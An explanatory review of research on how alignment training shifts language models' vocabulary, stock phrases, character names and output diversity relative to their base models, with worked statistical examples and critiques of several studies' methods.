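# How alignment training changes a language model's wording and internal activations

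## Base models, aligned models and how to compare them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, books and code. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train the base model further until it follows instructions and answers in ways that people prefer. This second phase is alignment training, which many papers call post-training, and it produces an aligned model, often released with "Instruct" or "Chat" in its name. The assistants the public uses are aligned models.

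As a side effect of alignment training, models write in a recognisable style and tend to give similar answers when a user asks the same question many times. Researchers study these effects by comparing an aligned model with the base model it came from. They look at the words and phrases each model writes, the probabilities it assigns to the next word, and its internal activations. The comparison is easy to get wrong because the two models need different prompts and write answers of different lengths, and one of them often fails to do the task at all.

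### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand items or more. In most tokenizers, "17" at the start of a line and "17" after a space are different tokens. Ansari (2026) notes in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* that a model can give the two very different probabilities, so finding the probability of the answer 17 requires adding them.

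The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. To write an answer, software draws a token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers.

Temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at $T = 1$, they have probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $T = 2$. Many set-ups also exclude the least likely tokens. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps only the smallest set of top tokens that together hold at least 95 per cent of the probability.

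The distribution itself can be broad or narrow before any of this happens. Ansari prompted models for a random integer between 1 and 30 and measured how much probability would have to move to make all thirty numbers equally likely. The figure was 0.135 for the base version of Google's small Gemma 3 4B model and 0.966, almost the maximum, for the aligned version. With the start of the reply already filled in, the aligned model gave the number 17 a probability of 1.000.

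### What each stage of training changes

Olmo 3's developers publish the model family's training data and intermediate versions, so researchers can see what goes into each stage. The 7-billion-parameter models were pretrained on 6 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion in a second phase (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*). At every position, training raised the probability of the token that came next. That objective doesn't reward useful replies, so a base model given a question may well continue with more questions, as in an exam paper.

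Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but trains the model on example answers, which pulls it towards the style of the people or models that wrote them. Olmo 3's "Think" line uses about 2.3 million examples, all written by two other language models.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on its own answers. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the high-scoring ones, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model. It takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the probabilities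 the model gave before this stage. Olmo 3's Think line used about 200,000 such pairs.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with a program that checks whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests. Olmo 3's RLVR stage used about 105,000 prompts and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. RLHF, DPO and RLVR all reward whole answers, so any feature that often appears in rewarded answers, such as a tidy list or a longer explanation, can become more likely along with the content.

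### n-grams, activations and the residual stream

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens, and a bigram is a sequence of two. The sentence "it is not only fast, it is cheap" has eight words and therefore seven bigrams. Because "it is" occurs twice, only six of the seven are distinct, which gives a unique-bigram ratio of 6/7, or about 0.86. Such ratios are a common measure of lexical diversity, the variety of words and phrases in one or more texts.

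An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. In a toy model with three numbers per vector, the token "river" might have the activation (1.5, 0.0, 1.0) at layer 1. The models that researchers usually study have a few dozen layers and a few thousand numbers per vector.

The residual stream is the vector that each token carries through the network. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds another vector to it. In the toy model, "river" enters as (1.0, 0.0, 2.0). Layer 1 adds (0.5, 0.0, −1.0), which gives the activation above, and layer 2 adds (0.0, 0.3, 0.0), which gives (1.5, 0.3, 1.0). After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into the next-token distribution. An aligned model starts from its base model's weights and keeps its architecture, so vectors from the same layer of the two models have the same number of entries, and a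 researcher can subtract one from the other.

### The matched pair

In the standard design, researchers give the same prompts to a released base model and to the aligned model its developers made from it, and collect many answers per prompt. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, used eight such pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used released pairs because both models in a pair share the same architecture and pretraining data. Comparing an aligned Llama with a base Qwen would mix the effect of alignment training with the effects of every difference between the two companies' data.

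Measuring diversity requires more than one answer to each prompt. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, drew 50 for each of 53 story prompts, to match the 50 human stories they had for each. When there are few possible answers, researchers can compute the probability of each one instead of sampling. Ansari did this for every integer, and for one model the computed probabilities closely matched 5,000 sampled answers.

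Comparing a base model with its aligned version shows the combined effect of everything that happened after pretraining. It cannot separate the effects of the example answers, the preference pairs and the prompt format. The aligned model also comes from a single training run, and only repeating that run with the same recipe can show how much the results vary by chance.

### The chat template

Developers wrap every conversation in a chat template, a fixed format whose special tokens mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Aligned models are trained on text in this format, but base models mostly are not. "The same prompt" is therefore ambiguous, and giving both models an identical string puts one of them at a disadvantage. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* that base models degrade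 or copy boilerplate when given chat-style instructions, while aligned models respond to a bare fragment of text with an assistant's preamble.

Anand and colleagues matched the content of the prompts but let the format differ. The base model received a short label, such as "The following is a short story", and the first 75 to 100 tokens of a human text. The aligned model received, inside its template, an instruction to write on the same topic and to begin with the first 50 or so tokens of that text. Some of the measured difference may therefore come from the format. To check this, they gave three pairs of base and aligned models the same raw text. Programs that detect machine writing still flagged the aligned models more often than the base models, by 31 to 90 percentage points, so the format cannot explain the whole difference.

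Running three conditions separates the effects of the weights and the prompt more cleanly. Peeperkorn and colleagues did this with five model pairs, testing the base model with a plain completion prompt, the aligned model with the same prompt, and the aligned model with its chat template. Diversity fell from the first condition to the second, where only the weights change, and usually fell again from the second to the third, where only the prompt changes.

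The chat template alone can make a model's output much less varied. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared the full template with the bare instruction on the same aligned models, using five models and nine tasks. Output was less varied with the template in 41 of the 45 combinations. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one story-completion task, the average distance in meaning between answers was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Some of the extra variety may come from the model continuing the bare instruction instead of following it. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), fourteen models wrote metaphors about time. With templates, they mostly described time as a river or a weaver, and without templates they also described it as a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

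Comparing probabilities also requires both models to be at the same point in the answer. Ansari's prompt for base models ended with "A:", after two worked examples, so a number had to come next. An aligned model in an open chat might start with a courtesy instead, so Ansari began the aligned models' replies with "Answer: ". Without that prefix, the smallest Qwen3 model in its default template opens a block of reasoning with its first token, with a probability of 0.99965. A measurement at that position would find almost no probability on any number.

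### Answer length

Aligned models often write longer answers than base models, and length alone moves most n-gram measures. Suppose that two models write in exactly the same style and one stops sooner. The first writes:

*the sea was calm and the sky was clear*

That is nine words and eight bigrams, all distinct, so the unique-bigram ratio is 1.00. The second writes the same words and carries on:

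*the sea was calm and the sky was clear and the sea was cold and the sky was dark*

The second model's answer has 18 bigrams, but only 12 are distinct because "the sea", "sea was", "and the", "the sky" and "sky was" repeat, so the ratio is 0.67. Its first nine words are identical to the other model's whole answer, yet a reader comparing the two scores would conclude that the second model has the poorer phrasing.

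Longer passages of real text also score lower. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), Shaib and colleagues scored 500 news articles by adding up the ratios of distinct to total n-grams for n from one to four. The full articles, which averaged 452 words, scored 2.637, while their first three sentences scored 3.041. In *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022), Liu and colleagues drew texts of different lengths from a single fixed distribution of words, and the ratio fell sharply as the texts got longer.

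One remedy is truncation: cut every text to the length of the shortest. Shaib and colleagues call this crude, and it is awkward in practice, since each new model can force a recalculation of all the earlier scores. Another remedy is to divide by the number of distinct n-grams that chance would produce. In the version that Karouzos and colleagues use, with $U$ distinct n-grams among $T$ in total and a vocabulary of size $V$, the score is

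$$\frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}.$$

The denominator is the expected number of distinct items in $T$ draws when all $V$ items are equally likely, although words in real text never are. The correction has almost no effect on short texts. With $V$ = 100,000 and $T$ = 1,000, for example, the denominator is about 995 instead of 1,000. The correction begins to matter only when the pooled answers contain many thousands of words.

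*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) shows how much such controls can change a result. The researchers sampled five explanations per question from three model pairs. On a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the unique-bigram ratio for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.751 in the base model to 0.717 in the aligned one. When they kept only the questions on which both models chose the same answer, and cut paired explanations to equal length, the drop shrank to 0.001. They applied both controls at once, so the result can't show how much of the drop was due to length. The aligned model's five explanations still overlapped with one another more than the base model's did, which suggests that the unique-bigram ratio missed a real difference in repetition and that some of the drop it measured was spurious.

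### Sampling settings and base models that lose the task

Both models need to run at the same temperature, or the experiment compares temperature settings as well as models. However, developers often recommend different values. The recommended temperature for Olmo 3's base model is 1.0, but Karouzos and colleagues ran it at 0.6, like every other model in their study. They found that this made the base model's diversity 11 per cent lower in meaning and 18 per cent lower in wording than under the recommended settings. The first stage of alignment training in the Think line lowered diversity in meaning by 62 per cent, so the choice of temperature cannot explain that result, though it could easily obscure a difference of ten per cent.

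A harder problem is that base models often fail at the task. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that, given a plain prompt, base models often produced repetitive text or something other than a story. Repetition makes a base model look less varied than it is, while off-task text such as recipes and forum posts makes it look more varied. Peeperkorn and colleagues therefore started every story, for both base and aligned models, with the first 20 tokens of a human-written one. The 50 different openings add some variety to the outputs of both. Springer and colleagues started the base models' outputs with "Once upon a time", but many still went off topic. Anand and colleagues used another language model to filter out degenerate base outputs, which makes the base model look better than it would in ordinary use.

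The base model is still less capable than its aligned descendant, and wrong answers add variety. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) acknowledges that its base-model comparison varies both alignment and competence, so it cannot attribute the difference in diversity to alignment training alone. When a program can check the answers, researchers can address this problem by also measuring diversity among only the correct ones. Karouzos and colleagues did so for a set of programming problems. Over all answers, the base model's diversity in meaning was 0.411, compared with 0.093 for the final model of Olmo 3's "Instruct" line. Among correct answers, the figures were 0.123 and 0.091, so most of the apparent narrowing on that task came from the final model making fewer mistakes. Stories and opinions can't be checked for correctness in this way, so the confound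 remains for those tasks.

### Base model or human text as the yardstick

Many studies compare an aligned model with human writing, but only a comparison with the base model can show what alignment training changed. Suppose that a phrase occurs 2 times per million words in human text, 6 times in a base model's output and 30 times in the aligned model's. The amplification ratio, which is the frequency in the output divided by the frequency in a reference text, is 15 against the human text and 5 against the base model. The base model already used the phrase 3 times as often as the human text did, before any alignment training. That difference may come from the mix of pretraining data, from machine-written pages in that data, or from the sampling settings.

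Human text is still useful as a third reference point because it shows whether a change moves a model towards or away from ordinary writing. Some studies compare human, base-model and aligned-model continuations of the same opening, controlling for length. The human text has to match in genre and length, and it should predate the spread of chatbots. For that reason, Peeperkorn and colleagues chose a collection of Reddit stories from before 2019. They note that the models may well have seen such stories in pretraining, which would make the base models' output more similar to them than to new human writing.

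With these controls, n-gram counts can show which words and phrases alignment training makes more or less frequent, and how often separate answers share them. Comparing activations can also show where in the network the two models differ. Researchers can then test a suspected cause directly by changing the internal vector and checking whether the wording changes too.

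## Words and phrases that become more or less frequent

The simplest way to compare a base model with its aligned version is to count every word and short phrase in text from both and look for those whose frequency has changed. Similar counts produced the lists of words that seem to mark machine writing, such as "delve" and "underscore", and of names that recur across stories, such as "Elara". These lists can mislead because the most extreme ratios usually belong to the rarest phrases, and because many lists compare an aligned model only with human text, not with its base model.

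### Counts, rates and ratios

Researchers split the base and aligned models' outputs into n-grams and count how often each one occurs in each set. Aligned models often write more, which would inflate their raw counts, so researchers convert each count to a rate per 1,000 words in its set. The amplification ratios in the example below are the aligned model's rate divided by the base model's rate.

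Suppose that a base model's stories total 500,000 words and the aligned model's total 1,000,000, with these invented counts:

| Word | Base count | Aligned count | Base rate per 1,000 words | Aligned rate per 1,000 words | Amplification ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 25,000 | 51,000 | 50 | 51 | 1.02 | 2.7 |
| crucial | 50 | 300 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 7.3 |
| theremin | 1 | 12 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 6 | 1.8 |

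"Theremin" has the highest ratio but the weakest evidence, because it is so rare. One more occurrence in the base model's stories would lower its ratio from 6 to 3, while one more "crucial" would lower that word's ratio only from 3 to 2.94. If the base model had never written "theremin", the ratio would be infinite. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of rare words, so some will have lopsided counts by chance, and a list sorted by ratio puts those words at the top.

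Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, encountered this problem with speeches about abortion in the US Senate. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the ratio for "April" was 7.4. Subtracting one rate from the other has the opposite problem, because it ranks common words such as "the", "to" and "of" highest. Requiring a minimum count removes the worst cases, but words that barely meet the minimum then top the list.

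### The log-odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior

Monroe and colleagues' remedy starts by adding some imaginary occurrences to both counts, in proportion to how common the word is in a large reference text. The researcher chooses a total, $\alpha_0$ words, and each word $w$ receives its usual share of them, $\alpha_w$. (The name comes from the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one.) With $y_w$ for a word's count and $n$ for the total number of words, and with A for the aligned model and B for the base model, the log-odds ratio is

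$$\hat\delta_w=\log\frac{y^A_w+\alpha_w}{n^A+\alpha_0-y^A_w-\alpha_w}-\log\frac{y^B_w+\alpha_w}{n^B+\alpha_0-y^B_w-\alpha_w}.$$

The next step is to divide this by its standard error, which gives a z-score:

$$z_w=\frac{\hat\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y^A_w+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y^B_w+\alpha_w}}}.$$

A small count makes one of the fractions under the root large, which lowers the z-score. In the example, suppose the prior is worth 100,000 words, of which "crucial" normally makes up 10 and "theremin" 0.1. For "crucial", the log-odds ratio is 1.04 and the standard error is $\sqrt{1/310+1/60}$, or 0.14, so z is 7.3. For "theremin", the log-odds ratio is larger, at 1.79, but the standard error is $\sqrt{1/12.1+1/1.1}$, or about 1.00, so z is only 1.8, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. "The" passes the threshold with a change of two per cent because its counts are so large. The z-score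 shows how sure one can be that a difference exists, but the ratio is needed to show how big it is.

On the Senate speeches, this method brought "women" and "right" to the top for Democrats and "baby" for Republicans. The prior based on general Senate speech also removed "the", "of" and "not" from the top twenty Republican words.

The formula treats every word as an independent draw, but words in real text depend on each other. All twelve occurrences of "theremin" may come from one story about a theremin player. Counting the outputs that contain a word, instead of its occurrences, reduces the problem, though outputs from the same prompt can still share a topic.

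### Single words

Research on the vocabulary of aligned models began with a change in scientific writing. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words whose use had jumped between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They kept the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than human scientists did. They found no sign that these words were especially common in likely training data or in any regional variety of English. They suspected that RLHF was the cause, but their first experiment with human raters was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have become wary of "delve".

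Juzek and Ward's follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compares a base model directly with its aligned version. They took 9,853 abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, cut each in half, and asked the base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B to continue from the first half. They used GPT-4o, another language model, to remove repetitive loops and remarks such as "Certainly, here is" from the output. This left 2.3 million words from the base model and 2.2 million from the aligned one. Software labelled each word's part of speech and reduced it to its dictionary form, so that "delve" and "delves" counted together. They then used a chi-square test to check whether each word's rate differed between the two models. Monroe and colleagues note that such a test selects nearly the same words as their z-score does.

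The aligned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 occurrences per million words, "generalizability" from 2.4 to 78.5, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. Juzek and Ward found that the aligned model also overused 813 of these words compared with the real second halves of the abstracts. Of 32 words that earlier studies had named as typical of machine writing, 28 were among the 814. These results cover scientific English and one pair of models.

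The order of the list is less reliable. Juzek and Ward rank words by percentage increase, which puts "nuanced" first at 8,342 per cent, but the base model's rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in its whole output. Calculated from their rates without a prior, the z-scores are about 10 for "underscore", 5 for "nuanced" and 4 for "radar". The top twenty by percentage include "radar" and other unexpected words such as "theanine", a compound found in tea. "Radar" also passes the significance test, because its occurrences are clustered. Several abstracts were about radar, and the aligned model kept using the word in its continuations while the base model did not.

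In a simpler experiment, *The One-Word Census* (2026) prompted the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 to "Pick a word" 200 times at each training stage. The base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 valid replies, and the word first appeared after SFT. It is rare in OLMo's alignment training data, but those data include examples of a made-up random-word tool, which returns "serendipity" most often, 21 times. Other favourite words are specific to one developer's models, such as "goblin" in GPT-5.

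### Whether people prefer these words

Juzek and Ward suspected that raters slightly prefer texts containing certain words, and that training on many such judgements magnifies the preference. To test this, they had the aligned Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They dropped versions that were too long or too short, or that contained any of 21 notorious words such as "realm", which left 8,710. They scored each remaining version by adding up its words' percentage increases in frequency from the base to the aligned model, then dividing by 1,000. Each use of "nuanced" adds 8.3 to the score, "radar" 2.6, and "of" 0.002.

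The researchers chose 30 pairs in which a high-scoring version (average score 7.2) and a low-scoring version (average 1.7) had about the same length. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire their raters there. They asked each participant to choose between the versions in 20 pairs. After removing people who failed attention checks or answered too fast to have read the texts, they had 4,039 choices.

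Participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4 per cent of the time. In a chi-square test, the probability of a gap this large if people chose at random is below 1 per cent, but the test assumes that all 4,039 choices are independent, although each person made up to 20 of them and each pair received about 135. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gave a preference of 0.524 with a z-score of 33.2, which they read as confirmation. However, that z-score measures the distance from zero, and chance is 0.5. The implied standard error is about 0.016, so the preference is only 1.5 standard errors above chance. By this stricter analysis, the experiment does not establish that people prefer the high-scoring texts.

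The results for "nuanced", the word with the greatest weight in the score, also went against the hypothesis. Participants chose the high-scoring version 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that readers may have learned to distrust the word, as they had with "delve", but they noticed the pattern only afterwards and call for more data. The two versions may also have differed in sentence structure. The word counts show that the aligned Llama uses these words more. The evidence that this is because raters like them is much weaker, since the experiment found only a small and uncertain effect.

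### Stock phrases

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) automatically build a list of each model's clichés in fiction. They generate 2,000 pieces of creative writing from prompts posted on Reddit, remove very common words such as "the" and "against", and count the remaining words, bigrams and trigrams. They then divide each item's frequency by its frequency in human text. The human frequencies come from wordfreq, a general database of word frequencies, for single words, and from Reddit stories and the old books of Project Gutenberg for bigrams and trigrams. The items with the highest ratios form the model's "slop fingerprint", which a second program can use to block the phrases as the model writes.

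For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the top trigram after common words were removed was "heart hammered ribs", as in "her heart hammered against her ribs", at 1,192 times the human rate. "Voice trembling slightly" appeared at 731 times the human rate. The single word "shimmered" appeared at 2,882 times the human rate, and "stammered" at 2,043 times. Genre must account for part of these last two figures, since characters in any fiction stammer more than people do in general text. Fingerprints are similar within a model family and differ between families.

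Paech and colleagues did not test base models, so their ratios can't show how much of the excess came from alignment training. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) covers both base and aligned models. Mahapatra gave 13 models the same 15 essay prompts, such as a request to analyse remote work, and collected 1,000 outputs from each. A program counted 24 fixed words, phrases, punctuation marks and layout features, and compared their rates with those in a sample of pretraining text. The sample was Dolma for the OLMo models, which were trained on it, and the Pile for all the others. On average across models, "in conclusion" appeared at 50 times the reference rate and "delve into" at 37 times.

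Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, had the highest rate of "delve into", at 178 times the reference. The phrase may have already become common in the web text that Llama was trained on. The high rate could also be a counting artifact, because the phrase occurs only about 18 times in the Pile sample's 30 million tokens. Mahapatra describes no filter for repetitive output, so a base model stuck repeating one sentence could add many occurrences.

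Sentence patterns are harder to count than fixed phrases because the words in them vary. Paech and colleagues found the pattern "It's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often in model output as in human writing. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of the Mandarin counterpart, shows that not all aligned models overuse it. Commercial models used the construction 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 in human text. Twelve open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, taken from the base, SFT and DPO stages of five model families, answered the same 1,061 prompts, and ten of them used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters. SFT or DPO alone is evidently not enough to produce the excess, which must come from something more specific to the commercial models, such as their training data or later training stages.

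### Character names

Names have the most extreme ratios. In Paech and colleagues' count, Gemma 3 12B used "Elara" 85,513 times as often as human text did. That ratio depends on a human frequency close to zero, as with "theremin", but the repetition is easy to confirm without a ratio. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using prompts as plain as "Write a story", and found that 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words. "Elias" was in 26.5 per cent of the stories, "Mara" in 16.7 per cent, "Elara" in 13.1 per cent and "lighthouse" in 51.2 per cent.

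Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source in the published training data of Olmo 3, whose 7-billion-parameter "Think" model was one of the four. "Elara" appeared 1.2 times per million words in fiction from the pretraining data, 108 times per million in stories from the alignment training data, and 1,221 times per million in the generated stories. The alignment data are therefore a plausible source of the name, but copying their frequencies can't explain how often it appears in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the alignment data contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0 per cent in the SFT data, 8.0 per cent among the preferred answers in the DPO data, and 10.9 per cent in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment training steers models away from the many stories with adult content or copyrighted characters, and so towards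 the harmless ones that remain. They didn't test this, and they didn't sample stories from the base model, which would have shown directly whether the names were already common before alignment training.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, avoid the problem of denominators by measuring repetition with no reference text. Their Slop Ratio is the probability that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, it is

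$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

For example, if four of ten characters are called Elara, two are called Elias and the other four each have a different name, the ratio is (12 + 2)/90, or about 0.16. A name that occurs only once adds nothing to the numerator, however rare it is in human text.

The researchers generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. With a plain prompt, the average Slop Ratio was 0.073. On average, a model gave its most frequent name to more than a fifth of its characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most frequent names in all four languages, although the top 50 lists had little else in common. The popularity of real names does not explain how often the models use these names. In French, Leo is the most common name in both the stories and the birth register, but it accounts for 16.6 per cent of generated characters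 and 0.7 per cent of births. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, as it gave its characters proper names in only 12 per cent of its stories and otherwise called them things like "the detective".

When the researchers banned each model's 20 most frequent names, the models overused other names instead. Gemma 3 27B overused "Hemlock", and a version of Gemma trained with Paech and colleagues' method to avoid clichés overused "Fitzwilliam". The total Slop Ratio fell, but the part due to names that had been uncommon before the ban rose from about 0.003 to 0.014. The share of characters with real English names, as recorded in US government data, fell from 52 to 20 per cent. A list of overused names therefore covers only the names a model overuses now, and the model would overuse others if those were banned. Like the other studies of names, this one did not compare the models with base models.

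### Openings and punctuation

The same 20 models also reused opening words across stories. In the median model, the most common four-word opening began 2.7 to 4.4 per cent of stories, and in the most repetitive model it began 22 per cent. Within a text, the clearest evidence from a matched pair comes from Juzek and Ward's abstracts, where "firstly" rose from 2.4 to 119.2 occurrences per million words between the base and aligned models, and "secondly" rose from 6.1 to 103.4. Mahapatra's models began sentences with "However" at 3.3 times the reference rate on average and never began one with "Certainly" or "Absolutely". The absence of those two openings may be due to the prompts, which asked for essays and left little room for conversational replies.

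On average, the models in Mahapatra's study used em dashes at only 18 per cent of the reference rate, although many readers take them as a sign of machine writing. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 129 per cent. The average for semicolons was 3 per cent. These averages mix base and aligned models, so they are weak evidence about the effects of alignment training, and they depend heavily on the choice of reference text. Semicolons are six times as frequent in the Pile sample as in the Dolma sample, probably because the Pile contains a lot of computer code, in which semicolons end statements. Compared with the Pile, an essay written by a person would also seem to have few semicolons.

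### Headings and lists

Layout features had some of the highest ratios in Mahapatra's study. Averaged over the 13 models, bullet points appeared at 31 times the reference rate, numbered lists at 19 times and headings at 169 times. The heading average is high mostly because of one model, the aligned version of OLMo 2 1B, which used headings at 2,097 times the reference rate.

That number is a clear case of an exploding ratio. Headings make up 0.000042 per cent of the Dolma sample, or roughly a dozen in 30 million tokens, perhaps because the software that extracted the web pages discarded their formatting. Multiplying this rate by 2,097 gives about one heading per 1,100 tokens, which is ordinary for an essay with a title. Headings are about 800 times as common in the Pile sample as in Dolma, so the same output would have a ratio of about 2.6 when measured against the Pile.

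The phrase "it's worth noting" never occurs in the Pile sample, so there is no ratio to compute for the 11 models that Mahapatra compared with the Pile. Mahapatra nevertheless lists the average as 0.0, which looks as if the models never use the phrase.

### Mahapatra's finding of no significant difference

Contrary to most of this literature, Mahapatra concludes from these measurements that alignment training does not cause the typical style of AI writing. Mahapatra compares four base models with their aligned versions by averaging each model's amplification ratios across the probes and testing whether the two averages in each pair differ. All four p-values are above 0.25. The first four columns below give the published figures. The last two are calculated from Mahapatra's numbers without each model's largest ratio, assuming the published averages cover all 24 probes.

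| Pair | Base mean | Aligned mean | p-value | Base mean without largest ratio | Aligned mean without largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 | 4.1 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

Three of the four averages rise, and OLMo-1B's becomes 13 times as large. This increase counts as insignificant mostly because of how the test treats a single very large value. Headings alone supply about 84 per cent of the aligned OLMo's average. Mahapatra does not name the test, but a t-test across the 24 ratios would give a p-value close to the published 0.26. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. If one of 24 values is a huge number $M$ and the rest are close to zero, the average and the standard error are both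 about $M/24$. The result is then about 1 and the p-value about 0.3, however large $M$ is, so the difference would still have been insignificant if the aligned OLMo had written ten times as many headings.

The average ratio falls only in the Llama-3.1-8B pair, because "delve into" supplies about 60 per cent of the base model's average. When the largest ratio is removed from each model, the average rises in all four pairs. This correction is crude, since the largest ratio can come from different probes in the two models, but it shows how much the direction of the result depends on a single rare phrase.

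A high p-value does not show that there is no effect. That would require a narrow range of plausible differences close to zero. For OLMo-1B, the published p-value implies a 95 per cent interval for the difference of roughly −75 to +270, compared with a base model average of 8. Four pairs are also too few to establish a consistent direction of change. Even if all four had shown an increase, a simple sign test would have given a p-value of 0.125. The Mistral pair isn't properly matched, because it compares version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the aligned one.

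Juzek and Ward studied one of the same pairs, Llama 3.2 3B, and found hundreds of words that the aligned version used significantly more often. They tested each word separately, on more than two million words of text per model, so one extreme ratio could not hide the others. The two studies used different prompts and types of text and measured different features, but Juzek and Ward's result is still strong evidence that alignment training changed this model's style.

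The base models' averages are already between 3 and 12 times the reference rate, so much of the excess over pretraining text exists before alignment training. Mahapatra attributes it to the prompts, which all called for explanatory essays. Such essays contain more headings and conclusions than pretraining text, which also includes code, forum posts and fiction. This part of Mahapatra's argument is better supported. It fits the data, although Mahapatra has not tested it by experiment, and it is a good reason to use the base model's output on the same prompts as the reference. A firmer test of the four pairs would directly compare the log-odds of each probe between the two models. It would also estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, because the 1,000 outputs per model come from only 15 prompts.

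## Phrases repeated across separate answers

A phrase that occurs fifty times in a model's output may be repeated within one answer or appear once in each of fifty answers. Only in the second case would people who ask the same question keep getting the same text. Researchers detect repetition across answers by collecting many answers to one prompt and measuring how much they overlap. This overlap is separate from the variety within each answer, and some common measures of lexical diversity barely change when the same sentence appears in every answer.

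### Measures of repetition

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number of n-grams, so the unique-bigram ratio is distinct-2. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, used it on early neural chatbots, which tended to give replies such as "I don't know". They divided by the number of words, while later studies usually divide by the number of n-grams. Researchers can compute the ratio for each answer and average the results, which measures variety within answers. They can also compute it once for all the answers pooled together, in which case repetition within an answer and repetition across answers both lower the score.

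Suppose that a model answers the question "How can I sleep better?" four times:

1. *Skip coffee after lunch, keep the same bedtime every night, and read something dull.*
2. *Above all, keep the same bedtime every night, with your phone in another room.*
3. *Cool, dark rooms help most people, but also keep the same bedtime every night.*
4. *If worries wake you, write them down and keep the same bedtime every night.*

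Each of the four answers has 14 words and 13 bigrams. No bigram occurs twice in the same answer, so distinct-2 is 1.00 for each. Pooled, the answers have 52 bigrams, of which 37 are distinct, so the score is 0.71. The pooled score would be the same if the 15 repeats came from answers that got stuck in loops but shared no bigrams with each other. Longer answers make the shared phrase harder to detect from the pooled score. If each answer continued for another 100 words with no repeated bigrams, pooled distinct-2 would be 437/452, or 0.97, but all four would still contain the same advice in the same words.

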